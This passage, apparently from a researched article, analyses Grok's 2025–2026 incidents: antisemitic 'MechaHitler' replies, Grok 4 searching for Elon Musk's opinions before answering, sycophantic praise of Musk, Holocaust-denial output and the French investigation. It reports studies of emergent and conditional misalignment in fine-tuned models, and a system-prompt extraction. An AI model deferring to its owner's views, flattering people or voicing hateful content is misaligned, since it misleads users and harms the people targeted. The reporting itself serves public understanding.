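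Another part of the rewrite may matter more. Wyatt Walls, whose screenshots had exposed the February instruction, said xAI had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. Mowshowitz quotes him and agrees that trusting individual X posts would explain some of what happened. xAI said in its apology that the old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". If Walls is right, xAI had made Grok more susceptible a day earlier, either on purpose or at least knowingly.

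On the night of 8 July, xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt, but it didn't mention the line in its apology. Perhaps the company suspected the line at first and ruled it out after testing. That would fit with The Decoder's report, in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, that a stricter version returned within days. But both sets of instructions were apparently in force on 8 July, and xAI published no results showing how much each contributed.

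### Could a prompt do this alone?

Several outsiders doubted this explanation. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the public "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced similar replies. He thought fine-tuning was the default explanation, perhaps with help from the prompt. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, argued that editing a prompt generally isn't enough to change a chatbot's whole personality, and suspected both the prompt and new training data. Messing also thought a change in training was more likely.

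These are reasonable arguments, but all three wrote or spoke before the apology, when the public line seemed the most likely cause. They hadn't seen the instructions to match a thread's tone and keep it engaging, which better explain why a chatbot would echo extremists. Other experts also thought that small edits could have large effects. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that "a single sentence" can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers. KVIA reports that Mark Riedl, who had also commented on the May episode, said the public line could have given the neural network access to circuits it typically doesn't use.

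Riedl's explanation still depends on those circuits existing. A prompt can only bring out what a model has learned, and training has made some models much more resistant to such prompts than others. xAI's ablations can't settle this because its staff removed lines from the prompt while leaving the model unchanged. The tests could show that a line was needed to trigger the replies, but not that a differently trained model would have reacted to the same line.

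One hypothesis about the training is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. Goedecke describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on thousands of examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave deceptive advice, suggested that people should become slaves of AIs and praised Nazis. His explanation is that a model has learned from text by all sorts of characters, and training that strengthens one trait can also strengthen related ones.

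An article excerpted by jmason (2025) argues that training Grok to be hostile to "woke" opinions might have pulled it toward the people who write that way, including Nazis. It quotes a commentator named Schou, who said that Musk keeps insisting his views differ from Nazism and the model keeps finding, "statistically, that's not the case". Mowshowitz thought emergent misalignment might well be a large part of the explanation. The two weeks between Musk's call for politically incorrect facts and his 4 July announcement would have been long enough for fine-tuning.

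There is no direct evidence for it, however, because xAI hasn't disclosed what it trained Grok on. A right-leaning chatbot also needn't turn out this way. Roon, a pseudonymous AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that thousands of tasteful answers to touchy questions would be enough to avoid it. He expected a model merely prompted to lean right to become a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions", and said this was apparently what Grok was doing.

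Prompts and training can also work together. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models that had picked up a Hitler persona through fine-tuning. Without a system prompt, the models identified as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the line "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to 69%, while "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" lowered it to zero. These were not Grok models, so the experiment can't show that xAI's model had such a persona. But it shows that a harmless-looking line can bring out a tendency learned in training, and that changing the line can hide it. Grok's good behavior after the fix therefore doesn't prove that the model had no such tendency.

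The best evidence for xAI's explanation is that the private Grok, used in its own tab or app, reportedly stayed normal while @grok was praising Hitler. Mowshowitz, a critic of xAI's explanations, wrote that all reports agreed on this. xAI said that no other service using its models was affected. If the same model was behind both, the immediate cause was almost certainly in the instructions or other software around @grok. More recent versions also show no lasting sympathy for Nazism. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Grok condemned it every time, even to a user who thought history was too harsh on the Nazis.

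Walls questioned whether the private Grok and @grok were the same model, suspecting that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 behind @grok before its official launch on the night of 9 July. His main clue was a reply about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, in which Grok wrote "I" as if it were Musk. Read connects this with Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions, and suggests that Grok became antisemitic because it was imitating its owner, whom Read considers an antisemite. One odd reply is weak evidence for either idea. But if Walls was right, the private Grok's normal behavior would be little evidence of how the model posting on X behaved, and xAI never specified in its apology which version that was.

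## Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, and Grok's conduct since

xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of 9 July 2025, about a day after it had switched off @grok's replies. At the launch, Musk said again that he wanted a maximally truth-seeking AI. Within two days, users noticed that the new model sometimes looked up Musk's opinion on a controversial question before giving its own. The searches appeared in its reasoning trace.

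### A one-word question about Israel and Palestine

The discovery reached Willison through several X users and then the data scientist Jeremy Howard. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes paying $22.50 for a month's subscription and reproducing the behavior on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and told it to answer in one word. He admits this is "an obvious gotcha question", but he was more interested in Grok's searches than in its answer.

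In the trace, Grok first wrote that it had no personal opinions but was "built to seek truth", and that a search might help with such a controversial topic. It then searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict, and used the filter "from:elonmusk" to search X for his own posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. Grok wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and that it was checking whether his views would guide the answer. It answered "Israel".

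A model writes its own trace and can leave things out, so the stated reasons deserve some caution. The searches are better evidence, because Grok ran them and the results became part of its input. But they don't show that Musk's posts changed the answer, since Grok might have said "Israel" without seeing them.

When Howard tried the question, he found that 54 of the 64 sources Grok cited concerned Musk. TechCrunch asked about US immigration policy, and the trace again included a search for Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok also searched for them when asked about abortion and the First Amendment. Grok did not do so when asked about the best type of mango, and it seemed to look up Musk's views only when it expected to make a political or social judgment.

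Grok didn't search for Musk's opinions every time. Chatbots generate text partly by chance, so the same question can lead to different searches. When an X user called wasted_alpha asked the question that called for a one-word answer, Grok looked for its own earlier statements on the conflict. It found no recent posts by @grok, searched the web for "Grok AI stance", and answered "Palestine". The answer may have depended on whose opinion Grok looked up, though two runs are far too few to establish that.

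Grok also responded differently when Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support". It ignored the one-word limit, ran three web searches and two on X, and wrote a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. In the last column, headed "Balanced/Substantiated Reality", Grok mostly favored Israel, for example by blaming Palestinian leaders' rejection of partition for perpetuating the conflict. Grok could evidently take a side on this subject even when the question didn't ask for its own opinion.

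### What the prompt said

The simplest explanation would have been an instruction to follow Musk, so Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, which it readily recited. The prompt barred Grok from mentioning its instructions "unless the user explicitly asks for them", and Willison took that exception as a sign that xAI wasn't trying to hide anything. He also asked for the search tool's instructions. Neither text included an instruction to look up Musk's views.

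For controversial questions that required a search, the prompt told Grok to find sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. Fifty-four citations about Musk fit poorly with the first instruction. The second may have made the problem worse by discouraging Grok from relying on journalists, although nobody seems to have tested this.

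Willison's best guess was that Grok looked for Musk's views without being told to. The prompt identified it as Grok 4, built by xAI, and its training had included the fact that Musk owned xAI. When someone asked for its opinion, it therefore searched for opinions that it or its owner had already expressed. Willison called this "a weird sense of identity" and thought there was a good chance that xAI hadn't intended it.

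His tests make a hidden line in the prompt unlikely, but they can't rule out a cause in training. If xAI's tutors had rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, the model could have learned to look up his views without being instructed to. There is no direct evidence that they did. Outsiders had little means of checking, because xAI had not published a system card for Grok 4, the document in which AI companies usually describe how they trained and tested a model. It is also quite plausible that the model learned this by accident. By July 2025 there were many articles online about Musk correcting Grok, and a model trained on them could easily have learned that his opinion mattered.

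### xAI's explanation of 15 July

xAI's first acknowledgment was a comment in the system prompt itself, which The Decoder reported on 13 July. It said that Grok should not automatically form its preferences from the public statements of its developers, Musk in particular, since this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". It added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Only a day or so earlier, in its apology for the replies of 8 July, xAI had stressed that the model was not to blame. Here it conceded that a change to the prompt would not be enough. It is unclear whether xAI ever made the promised change to the model.

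On 15 July xAI gave a fuller account on X, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One of the two faults it covered arose when a user asked "What do you think?" Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order "to align itself with the company". Willison had guessed almost exactly this four days earlier. xAI could inspect its own systems, so its agreement is some evidence that he was right, but it published no tests and may have just found his explanation convincing, as others did.

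The other fault appeared when users asked for Grok's surname. Grok doesn't have one, so the model searched the internet, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler", and gave that as its name. It was thus repeating a name from its replies of 8 July, even though xAI had deleted the instructions it blamed for them. Any chatbot that searches the web for information about itself can repeat what it finds in this way, and Grok's scandals had generated an unusual amount of material about it.

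xAI responded by adding more instructions. One told Grok to answer from "independent analysis" and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". If a user asked about such preferences, Grok was to give its own reasoned perspective. A separate line dealt with the surname. For questions about Grok itself, it warned that outside sources "cannot be trusted", and it told Grok not to search in these cases. xAI later appended "even when asked", presumably because users could still get around the rule by requesting a search.

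To xAI's credit, these fixes are easy to understand and check, but they don't make Grok independent of xAI. A model told to trust its "own knowledge and values" relies on its training, which xAI controls. xAI also didn't choose the more modest remedy of letting Grok say that it had no opinion. Grok had started from that position in the original trace, and the trouble came when it then searched for Musk's views.

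Musk does not seem to have commented on the searches. The explanation came from xAI, as it had in February and May.

In February, xAI could solve the problem by deleting a sentence an employee had written that protected Musk. The July behavior apparently didn't come from any such sentence, so there was no employee to discipline, and xAI had to add an instruction against a habit the model had acquired. Such a habit can reappear in a form the instruction doesn't mention. Mowshowitz had suspected the employee in February of guessing what Musk would want. Grok 4 was doing something similar, but its guesses were visible in its reasoning trace.

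### The prompts of 11 and 15 July

While xAI was dealing with the searches, it also changed the political instructions for Grok on X. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarizes The New York Times's later reconstruction of these changes. On 11 July, xAI told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". This changed some of Grok's answers. Under the 8 July prompt, Grok had said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but under the new one it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that scientifically there were two.

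On 15 July, xAI went back to an earlier prompt containing a line that permitted "politically incorrect" answers. It had removed that line a week before, on the night of the Hitler posts. In a statement the same day, xAI discussed Grok's surname and the searches but did not mention the line's return. xAI had never removed the line from Grok 4's own prompt, as Willison had noticed with some surprise on 11 July.

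If the line alone had been enough to produce "MechaHitler" on 8 July, another outburst would have been likely within days of xAI restoring it. None on that scale seems to have followed. This modestly supports xAI's claim that other instructions were to blame, though the line may still have been harmful in combination with them.

### The New York Times analysis

The Times published its analysis in September 2025. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago, through Grok's API, the interface that programmers use. They supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different times to approximate how older versions of Grok would have answered.

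This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the prompt, and the Times could do it only because xAI had begun publishing prompts after the May episode. It is a less reliable record of what people read on X, because @grok also received users' threads and search results there, and xAI may have changed the model in the meantime.

By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mainly those about government and the economy. The Times, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), reported that about a third of the answers "had moved to the left". Most of these concerned social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Times treated these exceptions to the overall rightward shift as a sign of how hard it might be for Musk to control Grok. The counts don't measure how far each answer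 moved.

Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok refused to answer a question about political violence, the subject of Musk's complaint in June, "without neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, it blamed the left. The July prompt came almost three weeks after his complaint and dealt with media bias in general, so the connection is plausible but indirect.

In another case, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", according to WBUR (2025), and the answer then changed to "low fertility rates", one of his preoccupations. This shows that Musk was willing to have single answers corrected because he disagreed with them, and that he saw no need to hide it. An employee, or a chatbot trained on the news, could easily have inferred what he wanted. This later episode doesn't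 disprove Babuschkin's statement that Musk was not involved "at any point" in the February change.

The Times also tested a version that xAI sold to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. That is the best evidence that Grok's political slant on X came from the prompt, not the model. It also means that xAI chose the slant and could reverse it quickly. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later adjustments moved Grok back toward neutral.

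### "Absurdly positive things about me"

In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk so heavily that it embarrassed him. Grok called him the "single greatest person in modern history" and ranked him morally above Jesus Christ. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* also quotes Grok rating him above Tom Cruise as a movie star and above Joseph Stalin as a communist. In another post, Grok said it would vaporize Slovakia to save Musk's brain. Many of the posts soon disappeared.

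Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me", and added a crude insult about himself. Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that a chatbot does something its makers tried to prevent. In July, he had also blamed manipulation by users.

Musk's explanation fits some of the examples. Users who asked whether he would make a better communist than Stalin weren't asking in earnest, and those who had noticed Grok's bias toward him were clearly competing to find its limits. But Engadget pointed out that Musk never explained what was adversarial about seemingly straightforward questions. The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* found that many of the prompts were open-ended and that Grok appeared to add the praise itself. The joke also depended on Grok already favoring Musk,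 because asking a chatbot to compare two people doesn't tell it which one to choose.

Musk named no technical cause. The July instruction against relying on his "stated beliefs" might not have helped, because Grok was giving its own opinion of him, as the instruction had encouraged, rather than repeating his opinions. Nine months earlier, Grok had named him as someone who deserved the death penalty. It is unclear whether training, the prompt or the many admiring posts about Musk on X caused such a large change.

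### The French investigation

That same month, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and had ventilation suited to that purpose rather than to mass executions. This is a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the post was still up two days later, with a million views. According to the German broadcaster DW, Grok eventually said the post was wrong and had been deleted, and cited evidence that more than a million people were killed in the gas chambers.

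The November post was worse than Grok's Holocaust answer in May, which had at least condemned the genocide. @grok blamed the May answer on the unauthorized prompt change. No such change is known to have caused the November post, which makes it harder to regard the May answer as a one-time accident. Still, a single post in one language is weak evidence of a general tendency.

Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Paris prosecutors had already been investigating X since January 2025, after complaints about its recommendation algorithm, including one from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that prosecutors added Grok's Auschwitz post to the case in November 2025, and later the sexualized images of women and children that Grok generated for users around the turn of the year. On 3 February 2026, investigators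 searched X's Paris offices. They summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither attended.

On 6 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges. The statement by the Paris prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2026) lists nine suspected offenses. Most concern child sexual abuse material, deepfakes and the handling of data. The last is the denial of crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok. The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. In French law this step makes someone an official suspect, but it is not a conviction and doesn't always lead to a trial. If the suspects fail to appear, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

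The request was apparently still pending in late August 2026. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, reports that Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the Paris cybercrime section, was calling in a book due out that September for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

X called the allegations "baseless" after the February search and denied any wrongdoing. Musk called the search a "political attack", and in May he described the French judges as "faker than a chocolate euro", according to Statement's *Musk Lashes Out at French Judges as X Faces Investigation* (2026). These responses don't explain why Grok wrote what it did about Auschwitz. The judges may eventually get an answer, since they can demand internal documents that xAI has never shown to journalists, but X said in July 2025 that it had not complied with French demands for its algorithm and for data on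 users' posts.

### What SpaceX told investors

By then Grok's legal problems were also SpaceX's, and SpaceX had to disclose its risks because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In an April 2026 prospectus, it warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into abusive images made with xAI's products, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* quotes the remark that such a loss "has occurred in the past".

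In the filing, SpaceX also warned about Grok's "Spicy" mode for images and "Unhinged" mode for voice conversations. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the filing's description of them as "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings". SpaceX said the modes could produce misinformation and abusive or discriminatory content, and could lead to lawsuits or drive away advertisers. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*, not the filing, connected this warning with the antisemitic replies of July 2025.

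The filing's warning doesn't match the 2025 incidents very closely. Users have to choose the "Unhinged" mode, and they know roughly what they will get. The replies about South Africa and the praise of Hitler came from @grok, the standard product, often in answer to people who had asked about something else. The passages that reporters quoted from the filing attribute the danger to deliberately provocative features and to future "misuse" by customers, and neither category covers an employee adding a sentence to the prompt.
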